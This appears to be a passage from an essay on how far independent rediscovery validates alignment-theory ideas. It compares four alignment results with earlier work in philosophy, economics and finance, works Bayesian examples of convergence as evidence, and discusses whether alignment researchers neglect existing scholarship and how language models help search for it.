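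Alignment theorists seem to have overlooked an idea from their own forum. *Reformalizing PD* also described a tournament in which programs simulate each other, with random numbers to keep the simulations from going on forever. It left readers to work out when such a program would cooperate with itself. Five years later, Barasz and colleagues dismissed simulation because it leads to an infinite regress. Four years after that, Oesterheld published a program that uses random stopping to avoid the regress.

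## How much independent rediscovery proves

Slepnev's "mini-crisis of faith" over Tennenholtz's paper was a normal reaction. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Merton calls such moments an occupational hazard and says that few scientists stay calm on learning that some of their best work is "only" a rediscovery. He thought scientists should expect rediscovery because, once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to a problem, its solution becomes almost inevitable and often more than one person finds it.

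The early evidence was mostly lists. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled one of nearly 150 cases in 1922, and Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives familiar examples such as the nearly simultaneous patent applications for the telephone. In 1961 Merton claimed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. Henry Cavendish, for example, made many discoveries that remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again.

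Merton also noticed that people kept rediscovering this thesis itself. He listed Macaulay, Engels and Einstein among those who had stated it, and called it a hypothesis "confirmed by its own history", but he complained that hardly anyone had developed it further.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched over 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same older reference. They found that breakthroughs tend to come in multiples, as Merton had said, though the distribution has a longer tail than his statistical model allows. Their test can overcount multiples, because two papers can displace the same reference without containing the same idea.

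Independent rediscovery doesn't make an idea correct. Merton attributed convergence to what people know and pay attention to, and people who share a mistaken assumption will converge too.

### When agreement is an illusion

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt used simple probability to explain why agreement between independent methods should count for so much. By his reasoning, if an argument needs all ten of its steps to be sound, and each is sound with probability 0.95, the whole argument is sound with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Three independent arguments of this kind for the same conclusion would all fail only about 6% of the time (0.4³). Wimsatt called a result *robust* if it stays the same across independent ways of reaching it.

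He also described a case in which the independence was an illusion. Biologists had long argued about whether natural selection acts on groups as well as individuals, and nearly all of their many mathematical models predicted that group selection should rarely matter. Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

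Wade re-examined twelve of the models and found that each made at least three of the same five assumptions. Five models made all five. The assumptions were all unrealistic, and each made group selection look weaker than it is. One was, in effect, that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce. Some of the modelers were sympathetic to group selection, so bias against it can't explain the pattern. Wimsatt attributed it to a shared habit of thinking of a group as just a collection of individuals.

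The biologist Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", where "lies" are models with different false simplifications. In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (1993) objected that models with assumptions in common are not independent, so they may agree because of those assumptions rather than anything in the world. According to Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2005), they also argued that agreement guarantees a true conclusion only if we already know that at least one of the models is true. Levins replied that he had never meant agreement to replace observation, which informs the choice of models and is used to test their predictions.

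The dispute continues in Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, which responds to a 2025 paper by Sober, Orzack and a coauthor. They argue that the usual defenses of robustness depend on learning tautologies, since it is a fact of logic that a model implies a result, and a perfect reasoner would already know it. Lehtinen answers that real modelers aren't perfect reasoners. When they derive a result without an assumption they had thought it needed, they learn something, and they can reasonably become more confident that the remaining assumptions produce it. But he concedes that this alone is not empirical support.

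### Putting numbers on a match

Suppose one group has proposed an idea, and we think it is as likely as not to be a natural concept. A second group is working on the same problem. Say it will reach the idea with probability 0.6 if the idea is natural and 0.2 if it isn't. If the second group does reach it, the probability that the idea is natural becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

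The inputs are invented, but they make it possible to see what happens when the groups may not have been independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that both took the idea from a common source, which would produce a match whether or not the idea is natural. The probability of a match is then

- if the idea is natural: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8
- if it isn't: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

so the probability that the idea is natural rises only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. Even a small chance of a common source does some damage:

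| Chance of a common source | Probability that the idea is natural, after a match |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 75% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 51% |

Agreement between the groups is also evidence that they share a common source. If the probability of a common source was 50% beforehand, it rises to 71% once we learn that the groups agree.

Additional groups raise the probability only if they are also independent. If a third group reaches the idea on its own, the probability rises from 75% to 90%, but if that group had read the second group's papers, the probability stays at 75%. The philosophers around Gauthier and McClennen are an example of the second case.

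Groups that look different don't necessarily provide independent evidence when they reach the same conclusion. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish evidence that depends on different materials, assumptions or theories from evidence that is probabilistically independent, and argue that the first doesn't guarantee the second. For example, a philosopher writing about promises and a programmer writing about source code seem to have little in common, but if both reject any theory whose followers end up poor in the same few puzzles, they are likely to keep similar theories.

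### Matches that people notice

People rarely write a post to report that they found nothing like their idea in economics. Slepnev was an exception, reporting that he had searched for earlier versions of his proof-based results and found none.

Suppose five other fields have independently worked on the problem, each with the same chances of reaching the idea as before, and we learn only that at least one of them reached it. The probability of at least one match is 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99 if the idea is natural and 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67 if it isn't, so learning this raises the probability that the idea is natural from 50% to only 60%.

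If we then learn that the other four fields missed it, the probability falls to 16%. A natural idea should have turned up in about three of the five fields, so the single match, though encouraging by itself, is now part of the evidence against the idea. Nobody has counted the ideas in alignment theory that have no older counterpart, so we can't infer from four striking matches how often the field arrives at ideas that others reached before.

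Loosening what counts as a match has a similar effect. If a vaguer standard raises the chance of a match to 0.9 for a natural idea and 0.6 for an unnatural one, a match in one field raises the probability that the idea is natural from 50% to only 60%, instead of 75%. If we also search five fields and report only that we found a match, the probability rises to just 50.3%. "Reminiscent of", the phrase Yudkowsky and Soares used for Gauthier and five others, is a very vague standard.

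Historians of economics have argued about how closely an earlier theory must match a later one to count as anticipating it. The economist Don Patinkin asked whether an earlier author's *central message* was the same as Keynes's. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* describes how he used this test to reject the claims that Michał Kalecki and the Stockholm School had anticipated Keynes. The paper criticizes him for neglecting what sociologists already knew about how ideas develop.

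Patinkin's test is strict enough to exclude quantilizers, even though their mathematics is identical to that of expected shortfall. The central message of expected shortfall is how much a bank could lose, while Taylor's is how to keep an AI from optimizing too hard. The 1993 update rule also fails, because Gilboa and Schmeidler recommended a different version of it from Kosoy's. Tennenholtz's copy-matching program passes easily because it has the same purpose as the one in Slepnev's draft. A mathematical test is more useful for reusing theorems, but Patinkin's is better for deciding who deserves credit for an insight.

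### The four cases compared

| | Independence | Mathematical relation | When acknowledged | What the later version added | What it missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional decision theory and constrained maximization | Unclear, with the same puzzles on both sides | Overlapping; they disagree after bad luck | 2017, in one sentence; Schwarz gave details in 2018 | Cooperation between copies that have never met; problems with no partner | Decades of objections; a theory of fair bargains |
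| Infra-Bayesianism and maxmin expected utility | None for the worst-case rule; likely for the update rule | Same worst-case rule; same form of update, used differently | 2020 for imprecise probability; 2022 for the update rule | Guarantees for learners; problems with predictors | Economists' work on dynamic consistency |
| Quantilizers, KL-regularized control and tail risk | Likely | Same distribution as in expected shortfall; only similar to KL control | Not in MIRI's 2015 announcement or Carey's 2019 paper | Drawing actions at random from the distribution | A sharper bound on hidden costs; a comparison with KL limits |
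| Proof-based cooperation and program equilibrium | Likely for both copy-matching and FairBot | Copy-matching the same; FairBot new | 2012, two years after Slepnev's proof | Cooperation between programs written differently | A folk theorem for more than two players, until 2012 |

Every pair draws on common earlier work. Functional decision theory and Gauthier's theory both come from work on the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesianism and the economists' theory both go back to Wald's worst-case rule. Quantilizers and expected shortfall are both built from standard probability theory. Both lines of work on cooperating programs started with the prisoner's dilemma and used Gödel's method of letting a text refer to itself.

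Some of these ancestors weaken the evidence more than others. Standard probability theory is so general that sharing it hardly makes two people more likely to reach the same particular idea. Newcomb's problem is much more specific, and anyone who starts out convinced that taking one box is correct will look for a theory that agrees. The agreement between functional decision theory and Gauthier is therefore the weakest evidence of the four, even though philosophers have discussed it most.

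Agreement within the alignment community is even weaker evidence. When Kosoy published infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends her theory to questions about which computations the physical world is running, another theorist commented that it showed "some amount of philosophical convergence" with her own recent work on "critical agential physics". Kosoy thanked her and said she would look at it, so she probably hadn't copied it. But both worked on the same kind of questions and posted to the same readers. If we put the chance of a common source at 80%, the match raises the probability only from 50% to about 52%. "Some amount of philosophical convergence" is also a much looser standard for a match than the one behind the original 0.6 and 0.2.

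Convergence is the strongest validation when groups with different aims arrive at the same structure. Kosoy and Appel wanted a machine to learn about a world too complex for it to model. Gilboa and Schmeidler wanted to know how a person with several probability distributions could sensibly revise her preferences. Both arrived at a rule for updating on an event that fills in what would have happened if the event had not occurred. Kosoy and Appel had looked for an update rule in existing work and thought there wasn't a good one, so they probably found this one independently.

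Different aims matter because they make a coincidence less likely. Suppose a group with an unrelated purpose would reach a natural idea with probability only 0.4, but an unnatural one with probability 0.05. A match then raises the probability that the idea is natural from 50% to 89%, compared with 75% for two groups with the same purpose. Quantilizers also do well by this standard, since Taylor, the risk managers and the robot planners who found the method in 2017 had quite different concerns.

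Lehtinen's argument about dispensable assumptions applies to the match on updating. The economists got the rule without a learning machine, so it doesn't depend on anything special about learning machines. But both sides needed a set of distributions judged by the worst case. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* warns that a result can survive many changes of assumption and still be false, because a false assumption may remain in every version. It also points out that becoming more confident in a result is not the same as having good reason to be highly confident in it. The match gives us reason to think the update rule is natural for agents that plan for the worst case, but no reason to plan that way.

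### Natural, correct and useful

People cite convergence in support of three different claims: that a concept is natural, that it is correct, and that it bears on real AI systems. The calculation above is only about naturalness, and the other two don't follow from it.

Natural ideas can contradict each other. Updating every distribution separately is at least as obvious as the infra-Bayesian rule, and Pires derived it from a reasonable axiom. The two rules recommend different bets on the urn with black, red and yellow balls, so at most one is right about that urn, although both may be natural. Skyrms and Lewis also converged on nearly equivalent formulas for causal decision theory. If such convergence proved a theory correct, it would prove causal decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject. Similarly, the primitive recursive functions have equivalent definitions, but all of them leave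 out some computable functions.

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why agreement seems more convincing than it is. Suppose you step on several scales from different manufacturers and they all show 300 pounds. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all wrong by the same amount, and if you do weigh 300 pounds, that explains the agreement, because your weight causes the readings. The facts about the world don't cause a model's results in this way. So if several false models agree, the truth of their conclusion doesn't by itself explain why, and we need a further explanation of how the two are connected.

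A decision theory's naturalness could plausibly lead theorists to rediscover it independently, because the structure of a problem steers the people who work on it. It is much harder to say how the theory's correctness would do so, because theorists can't observe which choices are rational. They can check a theory against their intuitions about cases, but those intuitions are part of what is in dispute, and people who already share them will agree for that reason.

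Naturalness may still be some evidence of correctness. Suppose natural ideas are correct 60% of the time and unnatural ones 40%, and that a match is evidence of correctness only because it is evidence of naturalness. A clean match that raises the probability that an idea is natural from 50% to 75% then raises the probability that it is correct from 50% to 55%. With a 50% chance of a common source, the probability that it is correct rises to 51.4%. One would have to think that natural ideas are nearly always correct to treat a match as much stronger evidence.

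Weisberg's defense of robustness is helpful on whether an idea bears on real systems, because he is careful about what agreement between models supports. His example is a family of models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is

rb/m

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m. The ratio falls, so the prey gain relative to their predators. This still happens if the modeler adds a limit on how many prey the habitat can support, or lets the predators get full, although other features of the simple model disappear.

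Weisberg says the models jointly support a conditional claim: if the number of predators depends mostly on how fast the prey grow, and the number of prey mostly on how fast the predators die, then a general pesticide favors the prey, other things being equal. An ecologist who wants to use this claim still has to find out whether a real population meets the condition and whether anything else interferes.

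The alignment matches also support conditional claims. Gauthier and the functional decision theorists agree that an agent that cooperates with its own kind will often do better if others can predict what it will do and treat it accordingly. Their agreement is not evidence of how well anyone can predict a particular AI system. Quantilizers are safe if the base distribution is safe, and FairBot cooperates with its own kind if it can search through enough proofs. Someone has to examine a real system to find out whether it meets such a condition. Carey's experiments had mixed results, but they are better evidence about whether quantilizers work in practice than the match with expected shortfall is.

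### The standing of the older idea

How much a new idea gains from resembling an earlier one also depends on which earlier idea it resembles. Philosophers have long disputed Gauthier's view, and he gave up the part of it closest to functional decision theory. A new theory's similarity to his is about as much a reason to expect problems with it as a reason to trust it.

Maxmin expected utility is better established. Kovach (2021) describes it as one of the earliest and best-known models of people's dislike of unknown odds. But it earned that standing largely as a description of how people choose, whereas Kosoy needs a rule for how a machine should choose. Kovach also says there is no obvious way to extend it to agents who receive new information, which is where infra-Bayesianism needs support. Although the theory resembles an established model, its update rule resembles one position in an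 unresolved debate.

KL-regularized control has the strongest record, because engineers use it and it works, at least well enough for training language models. That record is little evidence for quantilizers, which only loosely resemble KL control. Quantilizers exactly match expected shortfall, which is well established for measuring losses and choosing investments that keep them small. But its success in finance is no evidence that an AI should draw its actions at random from the top of a distribution.

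An exact match supports an idea in one way that doesn't depend on independent discovery. If two ideas are mathematically the same, every theorem about one is a theorem about the other, whether or not the second author copied the first. For example, Gilboa and Schmeidler defined update rules in 1993 for two kinds of agent, one whose probabilities need not add up to 1 and one with a set of ordinary distributions, and proved that the rules coincide for agents that fit both descriptions. That result holds even though the same two people defined both rules. Similarly, Taylor could have taken the sharper bound on hidden costs straight from the finance literature, whether or not quantilizers were a natural idea.

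## Whether the field neglected existing scholarship

Taylor could have taken a sharper bound from the finance literature, but only if she knew that her idea had a counterpart there. Several people have complained that alignment researchers routinely miss earlier work in this way.

### The complaint and the replies

In 2024 a researcher at Ericsson posted a survey on LessWrong that compared four topics in alignment with academic research. One was debate, a method in which two AI agents argue over a question and a human judges which of them gave the better information. Since the 1990s, academics who study argumentation have worked out formal rules for which moves an agent can make (such as asserting, challenging or conceding a claim), who may move when, and what counts as winning. *AI safety via debate*, the preprint that proposed the method, mentions none of this work, though other researchers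 later used the same kind of rules to make debate precise. The Ericsson researcher also complained that people who reverse-engineer neural networks overlook formal verification, which can prove that a network's outputs stay within certain bounds for a whole range of inputs.

The survey is weaker evidence about alignment theory, because its author skipped agent foundations as "too broad and too vague to cover" and praised a preprint on cooperative AI for covering earlier work well. A commenter thought some of the complaints were like asking why a paper on human psychology didn't cite work on mouse psychology. The researcher answered that nobody has to cite everything relevant, but authors should do a quick search with similar keywords and deal with any close matches.

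Another forum commenter said alignment researchers don't build on each other's work partly because of the subject and partly because of the forum. People "prefer reinventing stuff" because it is more fun and earns more karma, the points that readers award to posts. The commenter said academic journals wouldn't publish a slightly more elegant version of an existing idea. This is too generous to academia, since *Diabetes Care* published a rediscovery of the trapezoidal rule, and four academics each published the same copy-matching program.

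The dispute goes back at least to 2011, when Luke Muehlhauser told LessWrong readers that the site was largely a philosophy blog. He wrote that its standard positions had been standard for half a century among followers of W. V. Quine, a philosopher who thought philosophy should be continuous with science. Yudkowsky had written that he knew of no central collection of this kind of philosophy, and Muehlhauser replied that hundreds of philosophers do it.

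Yudkowsky answered that he had invented his positions in ethics himself and then searched Google for the most similar philosophical positions. He said that none was quite right for his purposes and that some wheels are "cheaper to reinvent than to look up and then modify". Muehlhauser agreed that reinvention is sometimes easier, and his own post had advised most readers to study statistics, AI and cognitive science instead of reading Quine.

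Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who works on AI safety, has complained about how LessWrong users treat academic work when they do encounter it. He helped develop *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a model in which a person and a robot share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but the robot has to learn what those preferences are. He meant it as a way to state alignment problems precisely, but says people from LessWrong attacked it as a failed solution. He also says their work still has "shockingly little connection" to research on how to act well with incomplete information. He described an economist who posted a theoretical paper on the forum, met only objections to its assumptions, and as far as he knows never worked on alignment again. Hadfield-Menell wouldn't identify the economist, so nobody can check the story.

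Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the forum had published over 100 posts on Hadfield-Menell's idea, that Hadfield-Menell had never explained himself there, and that his coauthor Stuart Russell had promoted the idea as a solution. Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, recalled that Hadfield-Menell had explained the intended reading to him several times from about 2017, and Chan regretted never writing it up. With that many posts, the forum didn't ignore the idea, but many of the people who wrote them may have misunderstood it.

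*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports a similar complaint from natural language processing researchers. They say that newcomers who study the inner workings of language models avoid mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Readers replied that much of the criticism was a few years out of date. One said that most people in MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, now publish at a main conference. Another asked how the community's insularity compares with academia's.

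### How other fields compare

This comparison matters because researchers in every field miss some relevant work from outside it. If alignment researchers do so about as often as others, the complaint is true but applies equally to other fields.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,775 on AI ethics, which covers subjects such as bias and accountability. The safety papers include preprints, since much safety research never goes through peer review. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field, and the researchers checked some of the scores by hand. They classified 95% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. They warn that when fields coexist with little engagement, researchers in each may rediscover the other's concepts without citing them. The safety papers were less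 insular, since 40% referred to ethics at least once, compared with 25% of ethics papers that referred to safety.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked instead at who writes papers with whom. In 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp, either safety or ethics. Of the pairs with one author from each camp, 16.9% were within five steps of each other in the network of coauthors, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. They stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure is 53% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration is unrelated to the division between safety and ethics. The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where alignment theorists publish much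 of their work.

A smaller study, *What holds AI safety together?*, maps the coauthors of 200 safety papers and finds universities at the center of the network, while the leading AI companies are surprisingly insular. The complaint is about how often alignment theorists cite economics, philosophy or control theory, which none of these studies counts.

Better data exist for AI research in general. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) finds that papers in machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing cite their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if citations were random. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) measured how widely the citations of about 77,000 natural language processing papers spread across academic fields. The index of this spread fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, though it did not decline in most other fields.

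AI researchers also cite newer work than they used to. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, analyzed about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields and found that the average age of the works cited in AI papers fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. They attribute this to how quickly new AI papers appear, not to a bias against old ones. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) reports that Nguyen and Eger's data show no such trend in traditional fields such as mathematics and physics. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) found in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* that papers with industry funding cite newer work than papers without funding.

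By these standards, most of the works that alignment theorists missed were old. *Morals by Agreement* was 31 years old when Yudkowsky and Soares published their paper. The economists' rule was 27 years old when Kosoy and Appel said they could find no good update rule, and finance researchers had known the formula for expected shortfall for at least a decade when Taylor proposed quantilizers. AI researchers in general might well have missed these works too. However, Yudkowsky and Soares drew on other old philosophy, including Parfit's 1984 book, so the age of *Morals by Agreement* doesn't explain why they left it out.

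The numbers don't show that alignment theorists neglect other fields more than AI researchers usually do. They might, but nobody has measured it.

### Testing the defenses

Defenders of alignment theorists say that literature searches often fail because two fields use different words for the same thing. This clearly happened to Slepnev, who used the wrong keywords when he looked for earlier work on cooperating programs. It may also have happened to Taylor, since someone looking for ways to limit an AI's optimization would be unlikely to search for "expected shortfall". Even specialists miss solutions within their own field. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. In practice, he marks a problem "open" when at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Some of the problems he marked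 "open" had already been solved, as described below.

The excuse doesn't apply to the other two cases. Yudkowsky and Soares would have found Gauthier's book by following up the paper of his that they cite. Kosoy already knew that economists and statisticians worked on imprecise probability, and Gilboa and Schmeidler had titled their paper *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*.

Some theorists also say that the older work answered a different question. In a 2020 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenters argued that alignment needs focused attention, so research with other aims probably won't help much with the core problems. They were responding to a post arguing that academics had contributed a lot without trying to. The post estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI, and assumed that even their relevant work was worth 80% less to alignment than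 work aimed directly at it.

The post compares this with the community's own efforts, for which one of its sources is a review covering about 110 researchers who published in 2019. If there are 90,000 academics, they match those 110 researchers as long as a fraction *f* of their work is relevant, where

f × 90,000 × 0.2 = 110

so *f* is about 0.6%. The author warned readers not to trust the exact figures, and the result depends heavily on what counts as relevant. But the estimate also leaves out economists and philosophers, who did much of the work that alignment theorists later matched.

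The defense that earlier scholars were asking different questions fails for program equilibrium, because Tennenholtz had asked the same question as Slepnev. It holds only partly for quantilizers, because although risk managers were asking a different question and Taylor had no particular reason to read them, their theorems would still have been useful to her.

Yudkowsky's remark about cheap wheels suggests a further defense: working something out yourself can be quicker than finding it, and may teach you more. If Slepnev had read Tennenholtz first, he might have been satisfied with copy-matching and never thought of using proofs, or he might have thought of them sooner. We can't tell from the record. Either way, this defense only justifies postponing the search until after the derivation. Turing worked out his own definition first and then proved that it agreed with Church's. Yudkowsky also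 described looking for the nearest neighbor afterwards, so his own policy required more than one sentence about Gauthier and five others.

Academics also ignored alignment work. David Krueger, a professor of AI, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed the field as "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". When Krueger asked alignment researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. This separation helps to explain why no economist told Taylor about expected shortfall. But a theorist could cite Gauthier whether or not Gauthier paid attention to the field. And when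 Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory, he named two earlier works, but the public version still left out both.

### What it cost

Lost credit is the easiest harm to document. Examples include the omission of Fisher's work and Gauthier's book, and Carey's silence about finance and KL control. Kosoy repaired most of the harm by publicly crediting Gilboa and Schmeidler within two years. Academics made similar mistakes, such as being slow to credit Howard with program equilibrium.

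The most serious documented harm is that theorists faced old objections late. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't discuss the long debate over Gauthier's view, so in 2018 Schwarz had to raise an objection much like Parfit's. Critics also repeat earlier work, and much of the 2026 argument between Bentham's Bulldog and his readers repeats points that Gauthier and Parfit had made by 2001.

Cases where neglect delayed a result in alignment theory are harder to find. The commenter who complained about reinvention claimed that building on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston would have advanced the community's understanding of agents by several years, but gave no evidence. Slepnev wasted some effort on results Tennenholtz already had, but only after proving his own main result.

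There is a clearer example of wasted effort in work on reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that researchers on evaluation metrics build programs that do nearly the same job. Fewer than 10% of the papers that either group cites come from the other, and the groups use different names for the same methods. The developers of a benchmark for reward models had concluded from its harder translation questions that the field needed "more sophisticated mechanisms". Gehrmann tried a small translation metric from 2022 on the same questions, which ask which of two translations people preferred. The results were:

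| Translation | Best large model tested | Metric from 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 86% |
| English to German | 69% | 68% |
| German to English | 71% | 59% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 59% |

The older tool was as good or better for translations out of English but much worse for translations into English. The benchmark's developers hadn't tested any translation metric.

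Outsiders also can't recognize a result when researchers describe it in private vocabulary, such as "quining cooperation". Slepnev largely fixed this in his case by finding the academic name. The reverse may have happened in the forum's disagreement with Hadfield-Menell, with theorists failing to recognize what an academic had given them. This example is less certain because Habryka and Hadfield-Menell disagree about what happened.

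### Searching with language models

Finding an old result under an unfamiliar name has become much easier. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe using GPT-5 to search for solutions to Erdős problems. Of the 685 problems then listed as open on Bloom's website, the model found published solutions to ten and partial progress on ten more. Sawhney and Sellke note that mathematicians had spent a fair amount of effort trying to solve problems that were already solved.

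The announcement also showed how easily people confuse finding a published result with discovering a new one. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found references that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post.

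Larger searches have had similar results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI screened 700 problems listed as open on Bloom's site and human experts evaluated the results. They counted 13 problems as dealt with. Five had apparently new solutions, and the search found existing solutions to the other eight. The survey also cites a public record of AI work on Erdős problems, which lists 77 for which people used AI to search the literature. For another category of 24 problems, an AI worked with little human help, and people found comparable published work only afterwards. Some of the older sources were obscure. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) mentions an Erdős problem that turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

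Alignment theorists therefore have less of an excuse for missing earlier work because they didn't know the right keywords. They can describe a quantilizer to a language model in plain words, or give it the formula, and ask whether anyone has used the same distribution before. They can also check the answer, since showing the match with expected shortfall takes only a few lines of algebra. A claim that Gauthier anticipated functional decision theory would be harder to check, because his theory agrees with it on some problems and disagrees on others.

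Language models can also reinvent existing ideas. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for overlaps with existing work in 50 research documents written by a language model. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased earlier work, with methods that matched step by step, or borrowed significantly from it. None of these documents credited its sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors did not reliably catch the copying. Reviewers may well miss such cases too, because they usually judge how novel an idea seems and don't search for its source.

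*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that language models, because of how they generate text, reproduce ideas from their training data without the citations that would show where the ideas came from. A researcher can then mistake an old idea for a new one. This also weakens independent rediscovery as evidence. If a theorist develops an idea with a language model and it matches something in economics, the model was probably trained on the economics literature, so the match is hardly any evidence that the idea is natural.
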